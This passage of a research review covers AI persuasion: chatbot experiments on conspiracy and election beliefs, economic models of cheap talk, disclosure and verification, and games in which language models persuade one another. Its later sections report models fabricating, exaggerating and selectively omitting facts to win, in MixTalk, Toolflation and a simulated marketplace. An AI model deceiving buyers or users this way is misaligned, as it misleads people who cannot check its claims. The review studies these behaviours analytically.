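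The single message addressed the participant's own reasons, but participants could not reply to it. It had 79% of the full conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so most of the persuasion did not depend on rapport or on wearing down objections over several rounds. Conversation probably adds something, but more people dropped out of it (5.1%, against 0.8% for the single message), and some may have left because it irritated them. Counting all the dropouts as unmoved reduces the full conversation's advantage from 2.9 points to 2.2.

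### Campaigning without facts

Facts can refute a conspiracy theory, but they may count for less when people choose between politicians, because that choice also depends on values, loyalty and personal liking. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In Canada, 1,530 people rated their preference from 0 (Mark Carney) to 100 (Pierre Poilievre) and then talked with an AI that argued for one of the two. In Poland, 2,118 people did the same for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

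In Canada, people whose AI supported Poilievre using facts ended up 10.0 points closer to him than people whose AI supported Carney the same way. When the AI could not use facts, the gap was 4.2 points. In Poland, the same restriction reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 2.2. Each gap combines the effects of AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so a single fact-based conversation moved people by about 5 points. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking with an AI that argued for Nawrocki without facts.

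The results for voting intentions are less consistent. Removing facts reduced the AI's effect on intentions to vote for Poilievre from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9. For the other three candidates, the estimated reductions were smaller and could have been due to chance.

In both studies, the instructions that removed facts also prohibited reasoning, and the election version dropped an instruction to address voters' concerns. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their version without facts lost specific facts, citations and precision together. It may have lost credibility as well. Someone who asks why a building collapsed and gets a story about grief could reasonably conclude that the AI can't explain the collapse. Like Petty and colleagues' students, participants may have judged the source's expertise by its arguments. Asking participants to rate the AI's expertise after each version would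 help separate the effect of credibility from the effect of the evidence itself.

### Whether the evidence has to fit the person

Costello and colleagues attribute much of the AI's success to relevance. A human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence against the theories people might bring up, whereas a language model can respond to each person's particular reasons. Their experiments did not test this explanation, however, because every version that used evidence also tailored it to the participant.

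Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic arguments directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They asked GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on how schools should handle controversial topics (1,819 participants). Some people read a generic message, and others read one GPT-4 tailored to their demographics and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case. A fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to change their minds, without introducing new arguments. The control groups read or talked about board games.

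The effects were around 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. These experiments could detect differences of about 2 points, so they give much stronger evidence that the effects are similar than the comparisons in *Just the Facts* do. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. The evidence view can explain both results, because the first three approaches made much the same arguments in different ways and the interview made none.

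The results fit less well with the claim that the evidence must be tailored to the person. Lin and colleagues also tested an AI in Poland that ignored voters' individual concerns, and the gap between the two sides shrank by only 1.6 points, though the true reduction could have been as much as 6 points.

The kind of tailoring may matter. Argyle and colleagues gave the AI people's backgrounds and general views, whereas Costello and colleagues gave it the reasons people stated for their beliefs. A general case for more immigration addresses objections that many people share, but someone who believes a theory because of one photograph needs an explanation of that photograph. The topics also differ. Conspiracy theories are mostly claims about what happened, which evidence can sometimes settle. Views on immigration depend partly on values, which may be why even good arguments changed them so much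 less.

Argyle and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that political information generally persuades people, but only when there are no strong cues about the sender's group. This condition favours the source view. Their own messages contained no explicit group cues. The resident might find the case for the congestion charge convincing from an unsigned chatbot but reject it from one carrying the logo of a party they oppose.

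### Trust and other differences between people

If only the evidence in an argument persuaded people, those who distrust AI would change their minds as much as those who trust it. To test this, Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Before describing their theory, participants had rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each additional point of trust was associated with 2.1 more points of belief reduction, relative to the control groups.

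| Trust in AI | Belief reduction compared with control |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 10.7 |
| Average | 14.1 |
| One standard deviation above average | 17.4 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Here it is about 1.6 points on the trust scale, and typically about a sixth of people are more than one standard deviation below the average. Less trusting people thus changed their minds about three quarters as much as the average participant. This is evidence against the idea that people simply defer to AI, but trust still makes a difference.

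The trust result could overstate or understate the effect of trust. The experiments did not randomly assign trust in AI, so people who trust it may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade. In the newest experiment alone, the association was smaller, at 1.2 points, and consistent with zero. The trust question was also very broad. Someone can distrust AI companies in general and still think a chatbot is well informed about the Kennedy assassination.

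Other differences between participants are informative too:

- **Earlier counterarguments.** People who had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as those who had not. This is slightly surprising on the evidence view, since familiar evidence should have less effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that what people hear elsewhere tends to be generic. People who had found earlier counterarguments weak moved less.
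- **Friends and family.** Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family shared the belief most widely, the conversation still reduced it by 7.3 points more than the control did.
- **Importance.** The reduction was 9.8 points for beliefs that people considered very important and 14.7 for the rest. The difference could be chance in this experiment, but a larger one from 2024 found the same pattern more clearly.
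- **Open-mindedness.** In one of the 2024 experiments, the effect was 12.3 points for people one standard deviation below average in willingness to revise their beliefs, and 19.8 for people one above. The researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have led some people to describe themselves as more open-minded.

Women moved 17.3 points and men 8.9 in the newest experiment, but the other three experiments showed no such difference. Age, education, religiosity and party made no clear difference.

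### Citations belong to both views

Costello and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief. They had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 tactics, which they combined into five groups. Scoring one standard deviation higher on facts and rebuttals was associated with 4.9 more points of belief reduction. The same increase for citing sources and experts was associated with 3.2 more points, even among messages with similar scores for facts and rebuttals. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no detectable association with belief change.

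These are correlations, and the AI was responding to what each participant had written. A participant whose theory rested on a claim that official reports clearly refute would tend to receive more citations, and might have been easier to convince even without them.

Even if citations did cause some of the change, it would be unclear whether they persuaded people through the evidence they gave or the credibility of their sources. In one conversation, the AI wrote that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, steel had reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. The temperature is evidence about why a building might collapse, while the institute's name is a credibility cue that gives the argument a source besides the AI. Researchers could separate the two effects by presenting the same temperature with the institute's name, a less trusted name or no name.

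Participants mostly pointed to the evidence when explaining their responses. Those whose belief had fallen usually mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not fallen complained of thin evidence, but also of bias. However, people may not know what changed their minds, and citing facts sounds more respectable than admitting they took the AI's word.

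### Evidence that participants did not check

Participants rated their belief again straight after the conversation and were not asked to look anything up. Anyone can assess some arguments without research, such as the argument that thousands of people could not have kept a faked moon landing secret for fifty years. But the researchers classified only 4% of the AI's claims in the first experiment and 16% in the second as logical points of this kind. Specific empirical claims made up 47% and 37%, and participants mostly had to take the AI's word for those.

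In the Bayesian model from the congestion charge example, suppose a participant is 80% sure of a theory, and the AI mentions a fact that would hold 80% of the time if the theory were false and 20% of the time if it were true. How much this changes their belief depends on *q*, the probability they give that the AI reports facts honestly instead of saying the same thing whatever the truth.

| Chance that the AI reports facts honestly (*q*) | Belief in the theory after hearing the fact |
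|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0 | 80% |

If the AI leaves the fact out, belief stays at 80% in every row, apart from any effect of the AI's opinion alone. Facts would therefore appear essential in an experiment that removed them, even if people responded to them only because they trusted the AI. The versions without facts show that an AI's identity is not enough to persuade most people, but they do not show that facts would persuade people who thought the AI was lying.

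In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that believers who thought they were talking with a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew they were talking with an AI. But both were trusted sources, so the result doesn't show that the evidence persuades people without trust. A harder test would present the same facts through a chatbot that participants had good reason to think dishonest, and let half of them open the cited sources. If the facts persuade people only when they trust where the facts come from, they should have little effect on participants who can't check them and much more on those who can.

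*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* found that conversations with AI corrected false beliefs but did not leave people better at judging claims for themselves. Participants' trust in the AI happened to be well placed in the 2024 experiments, where a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and 0.8% as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In the election experiments, the AI made some inaccurate claims despite instructions to be truthful, and the conversations gave voters no independent way to identify them.

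## The view that credibility comes from claims that can be checked

Most participants in the conspiracy and election experiments believed facts that they hadn't checked. Economists who study communication ask why a rational listener would believe an unchecked statement from a speaker who gains by being believed. They usually answer that the statement is informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, or when the speaker would be harmed by lying. On this view, the resident has good reason to believe that a charge cut traffic by a fifth if the chatbot's operator would suffer for inventing the figure. The theory describes what rational people should believe, so even if it is right about when chatbots deserve trust, it may not predict when people trust them.

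### When talk is cheap

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff and the receiver can't check it. They showed that the sender effectively reports only a range that contains the truth.

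Suppose a congestion charge could cut traffic by anything from 0% to 40%, with every value equally likely, and the chatbot has the true figure. The resident wants an accurate estimate, but the chatbot is designed to make that estimate 4 points too high. If the resident believed exact figures, the chatbot would report 24% when the truth was 20%. A resident who expected this would subtract 4 points, the chatbot would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

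Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the chatbot says "small" when the true figure is below 12% and "large" when it is above. The resident then estimates 6% after "small" and 26% after "large", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true figure is exactly 12%, the chatbot's target estimate is 16%, which is 10 points from either midpoint, so both words work equally well. Below 12%, "small" brings the estimate closer to the target, and above 12%, "large" does, so the chatbot never gains by using the wrong word.

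| How much too high the chatbot wants the estimate to be | Most that it can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact figure |
| 2 points | One of three ranges: 0–5.3%, 5.3–18.7% or 18.7–40% |
| 4 points | One of two ranges: 0–12% or 12–40% |
| 10 points or more | Nothing |

Messages therefore become less informative as the two sides' interests diverge. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that if those interests are directly opposed, talk is no more informative than "babbling", or meaningless messages.

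A camera firm that wants the charge approved whatever its effects can still be credible in some cases. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) describe earlier work in which a sender gains credibility by trading one topic off against another. If the firm's chatbot says that the charge would do more for air quality than for traffic, it makes one benefit look better and the other worse, so it may have no reason to lie about which is larger. Lipnowski and Ravid themselves show that a sender who always wants the same thing can become more credible by making its self-serving messages less informative. The sender has no reason to misuse a favourable message if that message benefits it no more than the alternatives would.

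People don't behave quite as these models predict. In cheap-talk experiments, senders usually reveal more than they would if they cared only about their winnings, and receivers trust them too much. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier researchers who attributed the extra honesty to a dislike of lying. Some trust in strangers is therefore justified, at least when they are human. A chatbot's honesty depends instead on its training and instructions.

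### When the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie

In disclosure games, the sender cannot lie but can withhold facts. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller can prove the quality at no cost, and buyers pay more for a product they think is better.

If quality runs from 1 to 5 and buyers assume that a silent seller is average, they treat that seller as a 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 then do better by revealing their quality. The sellers who remain silent now average 2, so those with a 3 reveal too. The average falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 reveal, and buyers conclude that anyone still silent has a 1. Economists call this process "unravelling". It makes every seller's quality known even though no law requires disclosure.

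Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, and the model that grew out of this work allows for senders who have nothing to reveal. Suppose five of ten sellers have proof, one at each quality level from 1 to 5, and the other five have none. The five without proof have an average quality of 3, or 15 points in total. Once the sellers who can prove a 4 or 5 have done so, eight sellers are silent, with a total quality of 15 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 21 and an average of 2.63, so the seller who can prove a 3 reveals it. The seven who are still silent have a total of 18 and an average of about 2.57. The process stops there because a seller with a 2 would lose by revealing it.

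| Stage | Silence means, if all have proof | Who reveals next | Silence means, if half have proof | Who reveals next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.57 | Nobody |
| 4 | 1 | Nobody | | |

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad news can hide among those with no news. A few uninformed sellers are enough to protect those with the worst news. If one seller in ten lacks proof, sellers with a 2 reveal it, but buyers value silence at about 1.7, so a seller with a 1 does better by staying silent.

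A chatbot that mentions no evidence against the congestion charge might be hiding some, or it might not have found any. The resident can't tell which, so distrusting the chatbot completely would be a mistake.

Even in simple games, people are less suspicious of withheld information than they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could disclose private information or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to receivers' leniency.

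### Choosing which facts to show

A chatbot usually has several facts it could show and can pick the most helpful one, like the camera firm with five studies. Farina and colleagues studied this kind of selection with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In their experiment, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew lettered balls from it.

| Urn | A | B | C | D |
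|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls drawn, and could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this probability was higher, whatever the urn's colour, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Everyone knew how many balls were drawn, which was 10, 50 or just the number that the sender could show.

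When senders had no spare balls to choose from, they disclosed only about two thirds of what they could, and the letters they hid were mostly bad. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they disclosed nearly the maximum but chose the best letters. Requiring senders to show something would have changed little in those sessions.

The urns show how much selection can weaken evidence. In ten draws, a red urn yields at least three A's 90% of the time and a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so three A's are strong evidence for red. In fifty draws, a red urn almost always yields at least three A's, but a yellow urn does so 89% of the time, so finding three A's is very weak evidence for red.

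Receivers partly understood this. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, exactly what Bayes' rule gives if senders show an A whatever the urn's colour. When the sender had chosen the A from fifty balls, the average guess fell to 0.64. The right guess would have been about 0.50 if every sender had shown their best ball, but some were more honest, so the researchers' fitted estimates put it nearer 0.55. Across messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their guesses about two thirds as much as they should have when the number of balls rose to fifty.

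A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", were more honest. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. In the sessions with three balls out of fifty, they made up 17% of senders and earned an average of 51 points a round, while those who simply showed their best balls earned 65. A firm that wants its chatbot to persuade would have the same reason to avoid this kind of honesty.

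### What checking costs and when it deters lies

Disclosure games assume that lying is impossible, but a chatbot's citation is only cheap talk until someone looks it up. Looking it up takes effort, and a rational reader makes that effort only if

chance of a lie × loss from believing it > cost of checking

Suppose the chatbot tells the resident that a £20 device will exempt their car from the charge. If this is false and the resident buys the device, they waste £20. If looking up the rules takes effort that they value at £3, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a lie is above 15%. The chance would have to be higher if checking sometimes missed lies.

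A resident who is only deciding whether to support the charge has less reason to check claims about it. One person's opinion hardly affects what the city does, so the resident loses almost nothing by getting it wrong. Even a 50% chance that a claim is a lie might not justify spending ten minutes reading a traffic study. Political claims can therefore go unchecked even when a false belief shared by many people would do great harm.

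The speaker faces a similar calculation. Suppose that a lie gains the firm 1 unit if nobody detects it and costs it 4 if somebody does. If readers check a share *q* of claims, and checking always exposes a lie, the average payoff from lying is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 4 = 1 − 5*q*

This is negative once *q* exceeds 0.2, so the firm stops lying when readers check more than 20% of claims. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a firm that loses nothing when caught has no reason to stop lying.

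Readers can't easily keep up this deterrence by themselves. If the firm stopped lying, checking would be wasted effort, so readers would stop checking and the firm would start lying again. With the numbers above, the outcome is stable when 15% of the claims about the device are false and readers check 20% of all the claims. If the firm's loss rose from 4 to 9, readers would need to check only 10% of claims, but 15% would still be false, because only at that rate are readers indifferent about checking. An outside auditor who always checked a fixed share could deter more of the lying.

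*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Random audits with penalties are one source of the lying costs in its model. Senders still inflate their claims when lying is costly, but listeners who expect this can allow for it, much as an employer discounts a glowing reference.

Lies are harder to deter in long, private conversations. An average conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI contains about 37 checkable claims. If one is false, a reader who checks one at random has less than a 3% chance of finding it. To deter the lie, the speaker's loss from exposure would have to be 36 times its gain. Lies are easier to deter in a newspaper because many people read the same article. If 100 people read a claim and each independently has a 1% chance of checking it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A chatbot can make a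 slightly different claim to each person, so a reader who finds an error in one conversation may not protect anyone else.

### How a proven fact affects unproven ones

Most arguments mix hard information, which the speaker can prove, with soft information, which they can only assert. In *Communication via Hard and Soft Information*, Dasgupta (2023) modelled a sender who can either prove the exact value of a single quantity or make unverifiable claims about it, known as cheap talk. Whether the sender ends up revealing everything depends on what they want the receiver to believe. A sender who wants to look as good as possible can't use cheap talk to stop this unravelling. Cheap talk can stop it only if the sender's payoff is "M-shaped", with two separate peaks, as it might be for a politician who wants to seem moderately left-wing or moderately right-wing, but neither extreme nor exactly in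 the centre.

Dasgupta's model has only one quantity, so it does not show how proof of one fact affects belief in another. Proof can have this effect in two ways. First, the facts may be related, a point *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) makes when introducing MixTalk, a game in which language models make both checkable and uncheckable claims. If the resident confirms that traffic fell in another city, for instance, it becomes more plausible that the air there improved. Second, the proof may change what the resident thinks of the speaker.

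The Bayesian model of the congestion charge can show this second effect. Suppose the resident again thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is an honest expert. The resident also thinks the charge is as likely to cut traffic as not. The chatbot proves a minor fact about parking, unrelated to traffic, and then says without proof that the charge would cut traffic.

| Chance that an honest expert proves the minor fact | Chance that a dishonest speaker proves it | Belief that the speaker is honest, after the proof | Belief in the unproven claim |
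|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 60% |

Without the proof, belief in the traffic claim would be 63%. The proof adds 11 points if honest speakers are more likely than dishonest ones to offer it, adds nothing if both are equally likely, and reduces belief if dishonest speakers are more likely.

In *Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information*, Bertomeu and Marinovic (2012) modelled managers who can pay to certify some facts about their company but can only make claims about others (soft information). Investors don't know which managers are truthful. In the model, untruthful managers are more likely to certify than truthful ones. Truthful managers certify more when their soft information is better, and untruthful managers, who exaggerate theirs, may be imitating them. A chatbot that proves several harmless facts before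 making a doubtful claim could be using the same tactic.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, ran an experiment in which receivers could verify only part of what a sender claimed. Each sender had two numbers from 1 to 9, and the receiver was supposed to accept if they added up to at least 11 and reject otherwise. The sender always wanted to be accepted and could claim any two numbers. Before deciding, the receiver saw one of the true numbers, which the sender chose in one version of the experiment and the receiver chose in the other.

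Senders usually revealed their higher number and exaggerated the lower one. A simple defence is to look at the higher number and accept only if it is 7 or more. This rule gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible pairs (81%) without relying on the sender's claim about the lower number. Receivers did worse than the theoretical best in both versions because their decisions were inconsistent. They earned about the same whether or not they chose which number to check, even though those who chose were less likely to see the higher number. Taking some account of the claims would have worked slightly better than ignoring them, since some real senders admitted that their numbers were too low.

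### Fixing the rules before the facts are known

A speaker can also influence a rational audience by committing in advance to how it will gather and report information. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further information, the judge would acquit everyone. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible must choose an investigation and report the result honestly.

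Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge, who therefore convicts all 60. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but is still right to convict given what the result reveals.

The prosecutor's power depends on commitment. If the prosecutor could change the report after seeing the result, every report would be incriminating and the judge would learn nothing. In slides for an experiment comparing these models, Frechette (2017) lists the standard predictions that cheap talk conveys no information, disclosure conveys all of it and Bayesian persuasion conveys some of it. When the receiver can't verify messages, greater commitment makes communication more informative.

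A chatbot's operator partly resembles the prosecutor, since it writes the chatbot's instructions before any conversation begins. But the resident can't see those instructions and doesn't know whether the operator will change them tomorrow. Publishing the instructions and proving that the chatbot follows them would make its answers more informative, but not impartial. The camera firm could openly commit to a pilot scheme that always reports success when charges work and three sevenths of the time when they don't. A resident who initially thought there was a 30% chance that charges work would be right to raise that to 50% after a reported success.

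### How well the assumptions fit chatbot users

These models assume that somebody checks the claims, that lies have consequences and that listeners ask themselves what the speaker has left out. Chatbot users often do not check. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, for example, were bad at spotting false claims. Even when Burdea and colleagues let people check for free, many did not use the check as well as they could have.

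Users who catch a chatbot in a mistake can penalize it by no longer using or believing it. The algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found suggests that this penalty could be severe. But users must notice the error first, and the penalty applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. It also does little to deter an operator that needs to persuade each person only once, such as a campaign in the last week before an election.

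Chatbot users probably find omissions even harder to judge than the students in Farina and colleagues' experiment did. Those students knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and after each of 30 rounds they learned the urn's colour and saw every ball the sender could have shown. The researchers analysed only the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn, and found that receivers were still too trusting. Someone talking with a chatbot about congestion charges doesn't know how many studies exist, may never see the ones it left out, and may not even realise that a long, well-referenced answer is a selection.

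An experiment could test whether checkability affects readers who never check. Researchers could give all participants the same argument from the same chatbot, and tell half of them that an independent auditor checks a fifth of the chatbot's claims and fines its operator for false ones. If readers reason as these models assume, the argument should persuade those told about the audit more, even if nobody opens a source. If readers respond only to the evidence in front of them, the audit should make no difference. Researchers could tell another group about an audit without fines, to separate the effect of the penalty from the reassuring effect of the word "independent".

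## How language models persuade when some claims can be checked

Mahmud and colleagues designed MixTalk, a game in which one language model tries to persuade another that can check only some of the claims. Because both players are models, the game shows how AI persuaders behave when they might be caught lying, but not how people respond to them. However, this setup lets the researchers know every true fact, decide what each player gains, and turn the checks off.

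### The rules of MixTalk

Each episode starts with a set of hidden attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The sender sees them all. In the used-car version, the receiver can check some attributes, such as the completeness of the service record and the car's mechanical condition, but not others, such as its reliability and how gently the owner drove it.

The sender writes a list of claims and a short statement in the voice of a car seller. It can omit or misstate any attribute. The receiver reads the message and can then pay to check a limited number of attributes, though some checks give unreliable answers. Finally, the receiver estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. Each player knows what the other gains, which attributes the receiver can check, and which ones tend to go together. For example, cars with complete service records tend to be reliable.

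The payoffs are

receiver's payoff = −ℓ(θ, θ̂) − λ*C*

sender's payoff = *g*(θ̂, θ) − γ*K*

Here θ is the list of true values and θ̂ is the receiver's list of estimates. The loss ℓ grows as the estimates get further from the truth, *C* is the total cost of the receiver's checks, and λ is the weight on that cost. The sender's gain *g* depends on the estimates, *K* is the total cost of its claims (a seller may have to gather documents, for instance), and γ is the weight on that cost. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, *g* falls to zero and the receiver gets the maximum accuracy score for that episode.

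In a simplified car sale with invented numbers, four attributes matter equally, and the seller wants high estimates of all of them. Each claim costs 0.03, and the buyer can make one check for 0.05.

| Attribute | True value | Seller's claim | Buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service record (checkable) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mechanical condition (checkable) | 1 | None | 2 |
| Reliability (uncheckable) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
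| Gentle use (uncheckable) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The buyer checks the service record and finds that the seller's claim about it is true. Since well-documented cars tend to be reliable, the buyer also believes most of the claim about reliability. Its estimates add up to 10 out of a possible 16, so the seller scores 0.63, or 0.54 after the deduction for making three claims. Correct estimates would have given the seller only 0.44 before the deduction. The buyer's errors add up to 3 out of 16, so it scores 0.81 for accuracy, or 0.76 after the deduction for checking.

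The seller misled the buyer without making any false claim that the buyer could have checked. Claiming a 4 for mechanical condition would have raised the seller's gain to 0.75 if the buyer believed it, but reduced it to zero if the buyer checked. With these numbers, lying would increase the seller's expected gain only if the chance of a check were below about 13%.

Mahmud and colleagues measure the players' behaviour in several ways, giving more weight to attributes that matter more.

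| Measure | Definition | Score in the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Attributes the sender leaves out | 0.25 |
| Fabrication | Distance between claims and the truth for checkable attributes | 0 |
| Exaggeration | The same distance for uncheckable attributes | 0.25 |
| Scepticism | Claims the receiver doesn't accept | 0.50 |
| Paranoia | True claims the receiver doesn't accept | 0 |

Omission can mislead even a suspicious receiver. In Mahmud and colleagues' example of an insurance claim, the sender reports a lab test and a diagnosis but leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver suspects that the risk factors weaken the claim, but also wrongly takes their omission as a sign of severe symptoms, and so judges the claim too favourably.

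### Good persuaders and expensive checkers

The tournament used five models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. They played in three scenarios, as job applicants and recruiters, patients and insurers, or sellers and buyers of used cars. Games had 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. Each scenario had five sets of rules at each size, with different costs, incentives and links between attributes, which made 30 variants. Every model played every model in both roles, for 90 episodes per pairing at each size.

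Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi, for example, was the best sender in the 12-attribute games but only the fourth-best receiver.

| 12-attribute games | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
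| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The inverse pattern depends on leaving out GPT-4.1-mini, which came last in both roles when the researchers combined the two sizes. The correlation between the two combined rankings is −0.8 among the other four models and 0.1 with GPT-4.1-mini included.

Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini did badly as receivers because they spent more on checks, not because they were especially easy to persuade. A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks, and accuracy hardly varied, from 0.83 to 0.86 in these games and from 0.75 to 0.77 in the 24-attribute games. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether models that persuade well are easy to persuade.

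The results also suggest that lying brought small rewards under these rules. GPT-4.1-mini left out about half of the attributes by weight but never misstated one, and its payoff as a sender was only 0.06 below that of Kimi, which fabricated and exaggerated a great deal. In the 24-attribute games, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook Kimi. No pairing was stable in those games, since one side could always have done better by switching to another model.

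### When nobody can check

To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the games between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. In a cheap-talk version, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. In a disclosure version, the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender made a claim about. Fabrication almost disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavourable information. The receiver was most accurate under disclosure, less accurate in MixTalk and least accurate under cheap talk. It also rejected more true claims under cheap talk.

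These changes go in the directions the economic models predict, but the comparison has weaknesses. The cheap-talk version removed the cost of making claims as well as the checks, so the sender may have told some of the extra lies because claims no longer had a cost. The receiver was bound to be more accurate under disclosure because it got correct answers without having to choose what to check. The instructions also stated the payoffs and told the sender to maximise its own. The results therefore show that one model can adapt its lies to the rules when told to win, but they don't show that a chatbot does so unprompted.

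Newer models differ widely in how much they exaggerate when buyers can't check their claims. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten AI sellers each wrote a description of one tool, and an AI buyer chose a tool for each of 360 questions using only the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer each one. They gave each seller a real sample of its tool's output, and their only instruction was to get chosen more often. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds.

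All five seller models came to advertise more kinds of data in their descriptions than the tools delivered. By the end, four of them (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made at most 0.8 claims per description that contradicted the sample they had seen. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 in the Amazon market and 3.3 in the Instagram market.

Buyers did about as well as before with the first four models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly identical, and buyers mostly chose the first tool listed. The share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from about 89% to 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by choosing at random.

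Tang and colleagues note that cheap-talk theory predicts inflated claims, because every seller wants to be chosen whatever its tool can do. Four of the five models exaggerated much less than predicted, just as human senders in cheap-talk experiments are more honest than their incentives justify. Buyers had no protection other than this restraint. In shorter reruns, Gemini 3.8 Flash also became much more restrained when an added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tool returned. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could make the claims checkable by publishing its own records of what each tool returns, but they did not test this.

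### When punishment depends on complaints

MixTalk punishes a lie whenever a reliable check exposes it. Real marketplaces often can't check a seller's claims and have to rely on complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, 2026) simulated such a market, with language models writing product listings. Instructions to be honest had little effect under competitive pressure. In the main comparison, 63% to 80% of the product features the models added were false.

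One of these models, GPT-4.1-mini, never misstated anything in MixTalk. But when the researchers told it to win at all costs in a different game, warning it that lies would damage its reputation only reduced its fabrication rate to 48%, so a model that is honest in one game may not be honest in another.

Yang and colleagues tested a rule that lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

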